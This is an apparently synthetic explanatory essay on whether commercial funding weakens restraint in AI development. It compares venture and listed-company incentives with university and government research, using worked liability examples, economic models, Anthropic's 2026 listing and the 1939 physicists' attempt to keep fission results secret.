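# Commercial funding and restraint in AI development, compared with government and academic research

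## The argument and its terms

Companies that answer to investors build almost all of the most capable AI systems. Critics argue that commercial funding, meaning money invested in expectation of a financial return, speeds the release of risky technology and makes developers less willing to hold back. They usually compare AI with older sciences, above all genetic engineering. In 1974 a group of American biologists called for a moratorium (an agreed temporary halt to a defined kind of work) on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed it.

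In March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, made a similar request about AI. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules, with independent experts to audit them. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but the pause did not happen. Development seemed to speed up instead, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, and Elon Musk, who had signed, went on to start an AI company.

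Rogers (2023), who reported on the biologists' debates as a journalist in the 1970s, compares the biologists' letter with the 2023 AI letter in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*. One difference between the letters has nothing to do with money. The biologists asked for a halt to their own work, whereas most of the 2023 signatories had no training run to stop. The contrast between the letters is a reason to look into funding, but it proves little by itself.

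### Who pays for risky research

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to return many times the stake. They get their money back when a company is sold or lists on a stock exchange. Once listed, a company can raise capital from stock-market investors. Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, more than twice the total for 2024, according to the annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Twenty-eight deals exceeded $1 billion each. The stock market now supplies comparable sums. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised more than $107 billion around its listing in November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

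Large companies can pay for AI with money they earn from advertising, software or cloud computing. Their managers don't need a new investor's approval for each project, though shareholders still judge the results. Google, for example, announced in November 2025 that it would spend $40 billion on data centres and other AI infrastructure in Texas. Large companies also buy into smaller ones, and Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the planned buyers in private sales of Anthropic shares. Stanford HAI put the 2025 total for private investment, acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings at $581.7 billion.

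In a government programme, the state chooses the goal, and officials decide who works on it and who may know about it. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In AI, the clearest case of large-scale state funding is in China, where the money goes to companies. Chinese government guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, while private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI companies in 2025. The guidance funds seek a financial return as well as strategic advantage, so their money is both public and commercial, which complicates any argument that depends on telling the two apart.

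To get an academic grant, a researcher proposes a project and other scientists judge it. The funder, often a public agency, expects knowledge and publications in return, and can also attach conditions. Rogers points out, for example, that any organisation that takes US federal money must still follow versions of the genetic-engineering rules that grew out of the 1974 moratorium. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, enforces these rules.

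Universities now build almost no leading models on their own. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which it chooses for technical advances, historical significance or citations. Stanford HAI counted 95 of them for 2025: 87 from industry, five from collaborations between industry and universities, one from a university alone and two from elsewhere. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The list is not complete, and a notable model need not be a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. Still, there are hardly any academic developers whose conduct can be compared with a company's, so the argument has to rely heavily on physics and biology.

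### What counts as restraint

Restraint means abstaining from, delaying, withholding or containing work because it may harm others, when holding back means giving something up. Abstaining, the most complete form, means not pursuing a line of work at all. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI over safety concerns, wants the top AI companies to stop putting their vast computing power into better models. Delaying is milder because the work goes ahead later, and its value depends on what people do in the meantime. Both the biologists of 1974 and the signatories of 2023 asked for a delay.

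A developer can also do the work and withhold the results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites the 2011 controversy over experiments that gave H5N1 bird flu new abilities as a precedent for restricting what scientists publish. A developer can also contain the work by continuing it behind barriers. Genetic engineers did this by using bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and AI developers can run a model on isolated computers.

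Submitting to outsiders, the last of the five, means letting people the developer does not control inspect the work and stop it if necessary. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. It does not count as submitting to outsiders if the developer alone writes it, applies it and can change it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and noted that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary.

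Self-restraint is restraint that researchers or companies choose, while imposed restraint comes from a law, a regulator or a condition of funding. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* makes the same distinction between halts that scientists called on their own work and a later one that the government ordered. (Asilomar is the Californian conference centre where biologists met in 1975 to replace their moratorium with safety rules.) In practice the two kinds overlap. Participants at Asilomar chose restraint because they feared that Congress would write harsher rules if they wrote none, and the NIH then made that restraint a condition of funding.

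Restraint, whether voluntary or imposed, should be judged by what the actor gives up. A company that postpones a product because it does not work has given up nothing, and a law that demands only what companies already do restrains nobody. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* recounts that OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape and safety implications" to explain its silence about how it trained GPT-4. That silence may have protected the public, but it also kept useful knowledge from rivals, so it is weak evidence of restraint. Applying the test means asking what the developer would have done if nobody else had been at risk. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, claims that the biologists meet the test because they acted at "considerable cost to their own scientific interests", but Paul Berg led the call for the moratorium and so is not a neutral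 judge. The test is also hard to apply from outside, because developers know much better than anyone else what they are giving up.

### Externality and race

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision, and that the decision-maker therefore has little reason to count. A small calculation shows how it bears on the timing of a release. Suppose that a developer gains G by releasing a system now instead of after further testing, that early release brings an expected harm H, and that the developer would itself bear a share s of that harm through lawsuits or lost customers. A developer that consults only its own interest will release early whenever

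G > sH.

For everyone taken together, early release is worthwhile only if

G + B > H,

where B is what other people gain from having the system sooner. Put G at $2 billion, B at $3 billion, H at $10 billion and s at one tenth. The developer comes out $1 billion ahead and the world as a whole $5 billion behind. The numbers are invented, but the gap appears whenever s is small enough. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, widens it for the worst accidents: once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, further damage costs the shareholders nothing.

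Two terms in this calculation weaken a simple case for caution. B can be large, and a developer that delays a useful medicine harms people. G also need not be money. A professor may win a prize by publishing first, and a government may gain a military lead, while strangers bear most of the risk in both cases. Critics of commercial funding therefore have to show that investors gain more from speed than professors or governments do, or that investors bear a smaller share of the harm.

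A race is a situation in which each developer moves faster than it would alone because it expects rivals not to wait. Rivals raise G, since a developer that pauses loses customers or prestige to them. They also weaken the moral case for pausing, because holding back prevents much less harm if another company will release something equally dangerous next month.

A race to develop a technology can begin without a profit motive. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, recalls that the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to urge an American nuclear weapons programme, so that the United States would develop the weapons before Germany did.

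### The five premises

The argument against commercial funding comes down to five claims:

1. Commercial funders gain from speed and bear only part of the harm that speed may cause.
2. Academic and government researchers lacked that stake, which is why they held back when their work looked dangerous.
3. Funding, not competition, makes the difference between developers who hold back and developers who do not.
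4. Special company structures and existing laws do not repair the problem.
5. Industry's record of voluntary restraint is poor.

The conclusion depends on some of the five premises more than others. If the biologists had selfish motives, the critics lose their best comparison, but the point about investors' incentives can stand without it. If a company structure or a law does work, commercial funding still pushes towards speed, but society has a remedy. Premise 3 matters most for deciding what to do. If competition causes the damage, moving AI into a university or a ministry would change little while rivals existed elsewhere.

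In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to change this. These claims are premises 1 and 4 of the argument. They added that companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that outsiders do not, and that not all companies would share this information voluntarily. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. Three of the best-known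 AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signatories did not compare companies with universities or governments, so premises 2 and 3 need support from other sources.

To show the size of the financial incentive, Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will be spent on scaling up AI over five years. Mills writes that frontier laboratories will have to earn a profit on that spending, "which means outpacing competitors". This treats profit and rivalry as a single pressure, as critics of the industry often do, but premise 3 requires distinguishing them.

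Posner, a professor of ethics and finance at New York University, compares today's AI engineers with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, who also saw the dangers of what they were making and felt they "lacked the power or authority" to limit it. The comparison is fair, but it raises a difficulty for premise 2, because those scientists worked for a government, without shareholders, and their misgivings did not stop the bomb.

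Commentators on Asilomar make the case most fully. Looking back in 2008, Berg advised scientists from publicly funded institutions to work out regulation with the public as early as possible, warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" (reprinted in Portside's *Scientists Call for Halt to Human Genome Tinkering*). *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports a similar view among participants at a 2000 meeting on Asilomar's legacy, many of whom had organised the original conferences. They thought that commercial conflicts of interest in genomics had undermined the legitimacy of scientists governing themselves.

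These writers agree that public institutions made restraint easier, but they give different reasons. Berg stresses motive, describing later controversies as "beset with economic self-interest". Quartz, drawing on Berg's 2008 article, adds that scientists in public institutions were free to meet and voice their opinions. Rogers points to control, saying AI companies are "none as easily regulated as academic institutions". Only Berg's point about motive supports premise 2 as it stands. If Rogers is right, academics held back partly because their funder could make them do so, and a government with comparable power over companies might get the same restraint from them.

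### What opponents say

Mills reports that some people, including President Trump, object to premise 1 by pointing out that companies face civil or criminal liability if their products are unsafe.

Premise 2 receives the most criticism. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) quotes the judgment that "self-interest, not altruism, was most evident at Asilomar", because scientists who refused any sacrifice would have invited stricter regulation from outside. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that company representatives also attended the conference, so it was not purely academic. For government research, AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes how a small group in the Manhattan Project secretly weighed the risk that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere and went ahead.

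Opponents of premise 3 can argue that rivalry between states produces the same haste as rivalry between companies. They can also argue that the number of parties matters more than commercial funding, since about 140 researchers could settle rules in one room in 1975, whereas Rogers counts hundreds of AI companies. Corporate scientists have also called for restraint, and according to Portside, some in private enterprise urged a moratorium on editing heritable human genes.

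Bengio and colleagues observe that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal requirements, which counts against premise 4. Against premise 5, they report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

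## What investors, universities and governments reward

Premise 1 is about what commercial funders gain and lose, and premise 2 is partly that professors and officials had less to gain from moving quickly. Testing these premises requires comparing what each kind of funder pays for and what it loses when the work harms third parties.

### Venture funds

Broughman and Wansley argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023) that a venture fund's success depends on one or two "home runs", companies that return at least ten times the money invested. The best funds have more failures than other funds, but also larger winners. Suppose a fund can back thirty companies that will each double its money, or thirty that each have a one-in-ten chance of multiplying it by fifty and otherwise go bankrupt. Most funds would choose the second group, because it returns five times the investment on average and the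 chance that all thirty fail is only about 4%.

The founder of one of those companies has a 90% chance of ending up with nothing and can't spread the risk over twenty-nine others. Law professors Broughman and Wansley argue that funds therefore strike an unspoken bargain with founders, who take bigger risks than they would like. In return, the funds let them sell some shares early, keep them in their jobs when the company struggles, and help them leave respectably if it fails. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (2025) describes the same help for founders of failing companies, and links the skewed returns to pressure for rapid growth.

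Share terms push founders the same way. Funds usually buy preferred stock, which entitles them to their money back before the founders receive anything. For example, suppose a founder and a fund each own half of a company in which the fund has invested $40 million. A cautious plan leads to a sale for $60 million. A bold plan has a 10% chance of a sale for $1 billion and a 90% chance of leaving nothing. If both held ordinary shares, the founder would get $30 million from the cautious plan and an average of $50 million from the bold one. If the fund holds preferred stock, it takes $40 million from the $60 million sale and leaves the founder $20 million. The founder's average from the bold plan is still $50 million, because the fund would get more from a $1 billion sale by converting to ordinary shares.

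Venture funds also work to deadlines. A fund typically lasts ten years, and its managers invest most of the money in the first few, so they need their companies to be sold or listed within a limited time. They pay in stages and can decline to pay again if a company misses its agreed milestones. Each round of funding covers twelve to twenty-four months, and the median gap between rounds is fourteen months. A founder who spends six months of an eighteen-month budget on extra testing has used a third of the time available to reach the next milestone.

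Delay can matter a lot to venture investors because they discount future income at high rates. Broughman and Wansley cite rates as high as 40% to 60% a year. At 50%, a six-month delay reduces the present value of a payout by about 18%, compared with about 2% at a rate of 5%. These high rates overstate investors' impatience because they partly reflect the risk that a young company will fail, but founders negotiating with investors still have to take them into account.

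A start-up that gambles on an unproven battery and fails may harm only its investors, but some companies grow faster by shifting risk to outsiders. Broughman and Wansley describe start-ups that hire without vetting, sell unfinished products and neglect compliance, and others that sell an illegal product in the hope that its popularity will change the law. They conclude that society bears risk for which nobody compensates it. Their formal model and cases, including Uber and the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, show why venture money might encourage such conduct, but not how much more harm venture-backed companies do than others.

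In an older theory, which Broughman and Wansley want to amend, venture investors monitor companies by sitting on their boards and replacing founders who perform badly. *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (Lerner and Nanda, 2020) lists the recent relaxation of that oversight as a concern about the industry. But stricter oversight would not necessarily protect outsiders, because investors on a board look for wasted money and missed targets, and a safety test that delays a launch can look like both.

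### Listed companies and staff who own shares

The largest AI developers need more money than ordinary venture funds can provide. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of that, $69.8 billion was due within twelve months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, so at that rate the payments due would absorb all its revenue. A company with commitments this large has to grow, and growth in AI depends heavily on releasing better models.

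Anthropic could still afford to pause for some months, though a pause of several years might have bankrupted it. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough for nearly two years of payments at the coming year's rate. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus, that the company had spent very little of the money it had raised.

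Outside shareholders cannot dismiss Anthropic's managers for being cautious, because the seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes. The share price can still influence decisions, because the company raises less from selling new shares when the price is lower. Expectations are also high enough that thezvi called a revenue increase of about 45% from the second quarter to the third "not good growth". Thezvi also thinks the company used the prospectus to play down the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal business. The prospectus nevertheless contains more than ninety pages of risks, as share prospectuses often do.

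Staff who own shares have a personal stake in these decisions. At the offer price, the founders' combined holding of about 10% was worth roughly $150 billion, and The Paypers (*Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026) expected the listing to create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former employees. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, as WGCU reported, which comes to about $1.9 billion, or little more than 1% of their holding. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day, but most holders faced sale restrictions for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to a year.

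Someone with most of their wealth in such shares has a financial reason to avoid both delays and accidents. A delay that disappoints the market may cost them the price of a house. An accident that ruins the company would wipe out most of their wealth, whereas a pension fund with shares in hundreds of companies would lose very little. Pay in shares therefore gives staff a financial reason to care about dangers to the company, including accidents that would ruin it, but not about how many people outside get hurt.

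### Limited liability and the decision to release

Limited liability makes people more willing to invest, since few would buy shares in an airline if a crash could bankrupt them personally. A worked example shows how limited liability affects the decision to release a system that could do more harm than its developer could pay for.

A company will be worth $100 billion if it releases a new system now. There is a 1% chance that the system will cause an accident that does $2,000 billion of harm to other people and leaves the company worthless. Waiting for more tests would cost the company $5 billion and cut the chance of an accident to 0.1%.

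| | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 1% | 0.1% |
| Company's value without an accident | $100bn | $95bn |
| Expected value to the owners | $99bn | $94.9bn |
| Expected harm to other people | $20bn | $2bn |
| Expected value to everyone, owners included | $79bn | $92.9bn |

Releasing is worth 99 to the owners and waiting is worth 94.9, so they release. For the public as a whole, counting the harm, releasing is worth 79 and waiting is worth 92.9, so it would rather wait. The owners count the full loss of their company in an accident, but they can lose nothing beyond that.

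The same figures show how much delay each side would accept. Write V for the company's value, H for the harm to others, and p and q for the chances of an accident without and with the delay. The owners will wait if the delay costs less than

V × (p − q) / (1 − q),

which is about $0.9 billion here. For the public, the harm belongs in the sum as well:

(V + H) × (p − q) / (1 − q),

or about $18.9 billion. Any delay that costs between $0.9 billion and $18.9 billion is worth having for society and a bad bargain for the owners. The public would pay 21 times as much, because it stands to lose 21 times as much.

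This calculation makes some large simplifications. It assumes the odds are known, but developers of a new technology have to guess them, and may guess too low when they want to release. It treats a certain loss of $20 billion as equal to a 1% chance of losing $2,000 billion, although most people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. It also leaves out rivals and what customers gain from having the system early. Leaving out customers' gains favours waiting, because the public would also want early release if it were worth more than $13.9 billion to people outside the company.

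A very valuable company also has much more reason than a small one to avoid a catastrophe. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1,300 billion at the end of their first day of trading. With that figure for V and the other numbers unchanged, the owners would accept a delay costing up to $11.7 billion and the public would accept one costing up to $29.7 billion, a ratio of about 2.5. But a more valuable company probably also loses more money for each month of delay, so it is not necessarily more willing to wait.

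### What narrows the gap

In the previous section, Mills's report gave legal liability as the standard objection to premise 1. Liability works well for accidents that a company can pay for. Suppose the harm were $20 billion, the company had to pay all of it and the accident did no other damage to its business. The owners would then accept a delay costing up to $0.18 billion, exactly as much as the public would. But the law cannot do much more in the $2,000 billion case. The owners already count on losing everything, so an order to pay twenty times what the company was worth would not change their decision.

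Liability also depends on proof. Bengio and colleagues point out that harm from AI is hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the business that built a product on it, or the user. They expect private actors to spend less on safety when harm is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace. If victims could trace the accident to the company only half the time, and the company otherwise survived unharmed, its owners would accept only half as much cost from delay, about $0.45 billion.

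Compulsory insurance could go further, because a company pays the premium before anything goes wrong. If a law obliged the company to insure against $500 billion of harm to others, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, the premium would be $5 billion for immediate release and $0.5 billion after the delay. After the premium, the owners could expect $94 billion from immediate release and $94.4 billion from waiting, so they would wait. Any cover above about $455 billion would have this effect. It would be difficult to find an insurer that has so much money and can judge the risk. Anthropic told investors that people might sue it over harm from its models and that it might not be able to insure itself adequately, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Insurance can even do damage if the insurer charges careful and careless companies the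 same, because a careless company then saves nothing by improving.

Customers narrow the gap when they want the same thing as the public. A bank that uses AI to check payments will pay more for a system that makes fewer mistakes. If the tests in the example made the product reliable enough to earn back $4.2 billion of the $5 billion, the delay would cost the owners only $0.8 billion, and they would choose to delay. A good reputation can be worth as much, especially to a company that plans to sell many more products.

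This works less well when the victims are not the customers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent. A customer who makes such an image may be satisfied with the product even though the person depicted suffers.

Shareholders sometimes have a wider interest in safety too. Large pension funds own parts of almost every listed company, so a disaster caused by one company would reduce the value of their other holdings. If the owners' other investments bore a fifth of the $2,000 billion loss, they would accept a delay costing up to $4.5 billion, close to the cost of the tests. But a fund with a small stake and few votes rarely has much influence. Anthropic's public shareholders have "zero voice" in how it is run, according to the L.A. Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

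With these corrections, premise 1 is strongest for rare, enormous harms to people who are not customers. It is weaker for ordinary defects, which a company may have good commercial reasons to avoid.

### When a contract cannot describe good quality

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) uses a model to examine whether governments should provide dangerous services themselves when private owners have a reason to cut corners. Its main case is prisons. A government can hire a company to run a prison or employ a public manager, but in either case the contract cannot describe everything that matters. It may specify the number of guards, for example, but hardly how well they should judge when to use force. Whoever owns the prison decides whatever the contract leaves open.

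The manager can put effort into cutting costs and into improving quality. Effort e on costs saves c(e) but does damage b(e) to quality. Effort i on quality brings a benefit β(i), after deducting what the improvement costs. If someone could choose both efforts for the good of society, they would increase each until one more unit brought in just enough to pay for itself:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1.

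(The mark ′ means the extra gain or damage from one more unit of effort.) A private contractor can cut costs without asking and keeps the whole saving. Improving quality pays only if the government agrees to a higher price, and the model assumes that the two sides split that gain equally. The contractor therefore chooses

c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1.

The contractor leaves the damage b out of its calculation, so it cuts costs too far. It also does less to improve quality than society would want, because it keeps only half the benefit.

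A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change, and so has to take account of the damage. But the government can replace the manager and keep using some of the manager's ideas. Let λ be the share of an idea's value that only the original manager can deliver. The public manager's conditions are

(λ/2) × [c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2) × β′(i) = 1.

With λ below 1, the manager gets less than half of any gain and so makes little effort to improve quality or cut costs. Private owners do more of both, which is why neither private nor public ownership is always better in the model.

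The table uses invented numbers to show how the answer can change. It gives the total gain to society, after subtracting the manager's effort, for two levels of damage. The cost saving is 4√e, the benefit from quality effort is 4√i, and λ is one half.

| Damage to quality for each $1 saved | Private owner | Public manager | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 cents | 1.00 | 1.86 | 4.25 |
| 25 cents | 5.00 | 2.73 | 6.25 |

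The public manager does better when cost cutting does heavy damage, despite making fewer improvements, while the private owner does much better when the damage is light. Both fall well short of the best result in the first row.

Hart and colleagues favour private provision where cutting costs does little damage, as in rubbish collection, or where there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives. They also favour it where a contract can specify the result. They argue that private companies should make weapons because weapons design needs innovation and a government can specify how far a missile should fly and test whether it does. Competition helps if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, which is their argument for letting parents spend public money at private schools.

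Public provision does better when cost cutting destroys nearly as much value as it saves, provided that innovation matters little or public employees have good reasons to innovate. Hart and colleagues think this is true of prisons, especially high-security ones. Only 4 of 88 private adult prisons in a 1995 census were maximum-security. After a riot at a privately run detention centre in New Jersey, an inquiry found that the contractor had told its guards not to share information with immigration officials working there. The officials had not done all they could to enforce the contract.

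AI companies mostly sell to businesses and individuals, not to governments. But Hart and colleagues note that a regulation can be read as an incomplete contract between a state and a company, so their reasoning still applies if regulators cannot specify safe AI as precisely as a missile's range. They cannot yet do so. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot give robust, quantitative assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and that tests before release poorly predict behaviour in use. Innovation in AI is also very valuable, which favours private companies. Together, these conditions make AI most like health care, where Hart and colleagues found large gains from innovation, large damage from cost cutting and customers who often cannot judge what they are getting, but reached no general verdict.

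Hart and colleagues assume that the damage from cutting a cost never exceeds the saving, which favours private ownership. In the release example, skipping the tests saves $5 billion but adds $18 billion to the expected harm. Where such cuts are possible, the case against leaving the decision to private owners is stronger than it is in their model. They add that separating ownership from management does not remove the problem, because owners and managers can share the savings.

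### What universities reward

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) distinguishes universities from companies by who decides what a scientist works on. In their model, university scientists choose their own projects and methods, while a company's managers can direct its scientists to whatever they expect to pay best. Scientists value the freedom and accept lower wages for it. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of biologists with several job offers that suggests a difference of about 20% to 30% of salary.

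Their model compares a practical line of work, which may lead to a product, with an alternative that a scientist may happen to find more interesting. The scientist prefers the practical work with probability α, and doing the less attractive work costs the scientist an amount z in lost enjoyment. If R is the wage a scientist could earn outside research, a university can pay R. A company has to pay R + (1 − α)z, to make up for the chance that its scientists will have to do work they dislike. At the last stage before a product worth V, with a probability p of success if the scientist does the practical work, one scientist brings an expected profit of

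pV − R − (1 − α)z in a company, and αpV − R in a university.

The company does better whenever pV is greater than z. Close to a large payoff, the extra wage is small compared with the gain from having everyone on the task. At an early stage the expected payoff is much smaller, and it is better to employ scientists who cost less and choose their own work. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research succeed. If the chance that the last nine will all succeed is only one in a thousand, success in the first is worth about $10 million.

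This theory is about productivity, but the freedom it describes also matters for restraint. A university scientist who thinks a project is dangerous can work on something else and keep the job. A company scientist can object, but managers may insist, and in the model they cannot credibly promise not to. Academic freedom makes it easier to refuse dangerous work, which supports premise 2.

Scientists' freedom to choose their own research also makes it harder to stop anyone else's. Suppose that twenty laboratories could each do a dangerous experiment, and each has a 90% chance of deciding against it. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty refuse is only about 12%. If they share the same worries and decide alike, it is 90%. Aghion and colleagues assume that all scientists at a given stage like or dislike the same work, mainly to simplify the mathematics. The chance of restraint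 depends heavily on that assumption, and scientists can make it more realistic by meeting and agreeing on what to avoid. Within a company, one executive can stop a project that hundreds of employees want to continue.

Freedom to refuse also does not give scientists a motive to refuse. Science rewards whoever reports a discovery first, and the runner-up may get little credit for equally good work. A researcher with a fixed-term job or a grant about to run out may need a result this year. Aghion and colleagues themselves mention professional prestige as a reason for choosing one project over another. The arithmetic in the release example is the same for a scientist's career as for a company. If waiting would reduce the career's value by 5% and an accident would end it, a scientist who thought only of the career would not wait. The better argument for universities is that less depends on speed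 there. An established professor who publishes a year late still draws a salary and has not signed contracts that assume rapid growth.

Academics customarily publish what they find, and Aghion and colleagues build this into their model for any result that a university does not sell. Openness helps outsiders spot mistakes and dangers. AI companies, by contrast, usually disclose little about their training data, which protects their trade secrets but, as Bengio and colleagues note, can also conceal bad practices and makes risks harder to assess. The custom of publishing also makes it difficult for academics to withhold a dangerous method, because a scientist who keeps one secret gives up credit and breaks a professional norm. Nobody can recall the method once it is published.

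Universities have also become more commercial since the biologists' moratorium. In 1980 the Bayh-Dole Act allowed American universities to patent and sell discoveries funded by federal grants. University scientists received about 500 patents in 1982 and more than 3,100 in 1998. Aghion and colleagues worry about selling ideas too early, because a company choosing between two projects will often put all its scientists on the one closer to a product, even if the other is worth more in the long run. By the same reasoning, companies will tend to neglect safety research whose benefits are several steps away, while paying for work that makes the next product more reliable.

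### What governments reward

Governments set up programmes to carry out a mission, and the officials in charge advance by completing it. They have no shareholders to satisfy, but they still face time pressure. A minister may want results before an election, an agency before the next budget, and a general before an enemy has the same weapon. Bengio and colleagues observe that governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, and may hesitate to adopt safety measures that could slow their own country's developers.

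The release example also applies to an official, with political standing in place of money. Suppose the official has 100 points of standing and would lose 5 by missing a deadline. The accident is as likely as before, but it would end the official's career only if the official were blamed. In a secret programme, the official may escape blame because the public never learns what happened, or learns only after the official has retired. If the chance of blame after an accident is one in five, the official can expect to keep 99.8 points by releasing now and about 95 by waiting, and so releases. The official would accept a delay only if it meant losing no more than 0.18 points, a fifth of what the company's owners would give up in proportion to what they have.

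Legal immunity further weakens officials' incentive to be careful. In many countries people can sue the state only where it has agreed to let them. American federal law allows claims for many kinds of negligence by government employees, but not for harm caused by officials' policy choices. A government can pay for far more damage than a company can, which is better for victims, but the money comes from taxpayers and the official who made the decision loses nothing directly.

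Officials can also err by waiting too long. A regulator who approves a harmful product may lose their job, while few people notice a useful product that arrives late. Suppose such an official is certain to be blamed for an accident but loses only half a point for a delay that costs the public $30 billion. The official expects 99 points from going ahead and 99.4 from waiting, and so waits, even though the delay would be worthwhile for the public only if it cost $18.9 billion or less. Whether public officials hurry or stall depends on what they get credit and blame for, so it matters whether a government gives AI to an agency that builds things or one that approves them.

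Hart and colleagues also consider politicians who serve themselves. A corrupt politician may sell a public service too cheaply in return for a bribe, or write a contract that fails to protect the public. A politician who wants the votes of public employees may keep a service in state hands and overstaff it. Quality may then even be higher than it needs to be, as they suspected of some European state airlines. But a programme that supplies many jobs is harder to close, so state ownership can weaken restraint when the work should be abandoned.

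Their strongest argument for government is about control. They imagine a state that has sold its nuclear weapons to a company. If the company seemed about to misuse them, the state would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, perhaps until it was too late. By contrast, a state can dismiss a general on suspicion. A government that ran its own AI programme could likewise stop the work at once, without proving that anyone had broken a rule. But the decision would belong to officials with their own deadlines and secrets, and the official in the example chose to release despite having the power to wait.

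## Nuclear physics: from voluntary secrecy to a state programme

Premise 2 is that academic and government researchers held back from dangerous work because they had no financial stake in it. Nuclear physics is a good test because investors played little part in its most dangerous years. In 1939 and 1940 university physicists tried to keep their own results out of print. The American government then took over the research and built the atomic bomb.

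### The attempt of 1939

In fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. If each split also frees more than one neutron on average, and enough of them split other nuclei, the result is a chain reaction that could drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea and had the British government keep the patent secret. According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists suspected that Szilard wanted to make money from the patent, which they thought incompatible with disinterested science.

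News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who had no job at the time, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on it quiet, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down a possibility he considered unlikely and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. He said a cable would follow if they agreed to stop. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning the uranium work at Columbia but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March the Paris group published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

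The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority vote and asked the journal to delay publication. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, praises this vote. Voting prevents the least worried person from deciding for everybody, as happens when anyone can publish alone.

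Szilard's friends tried to extend the agreement abroad. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised their support, as did a group in Washington working on the same problem. Niels Bohr, the most eminent of those consulted, doubted that the work could be kept secret but agreed to the plan.

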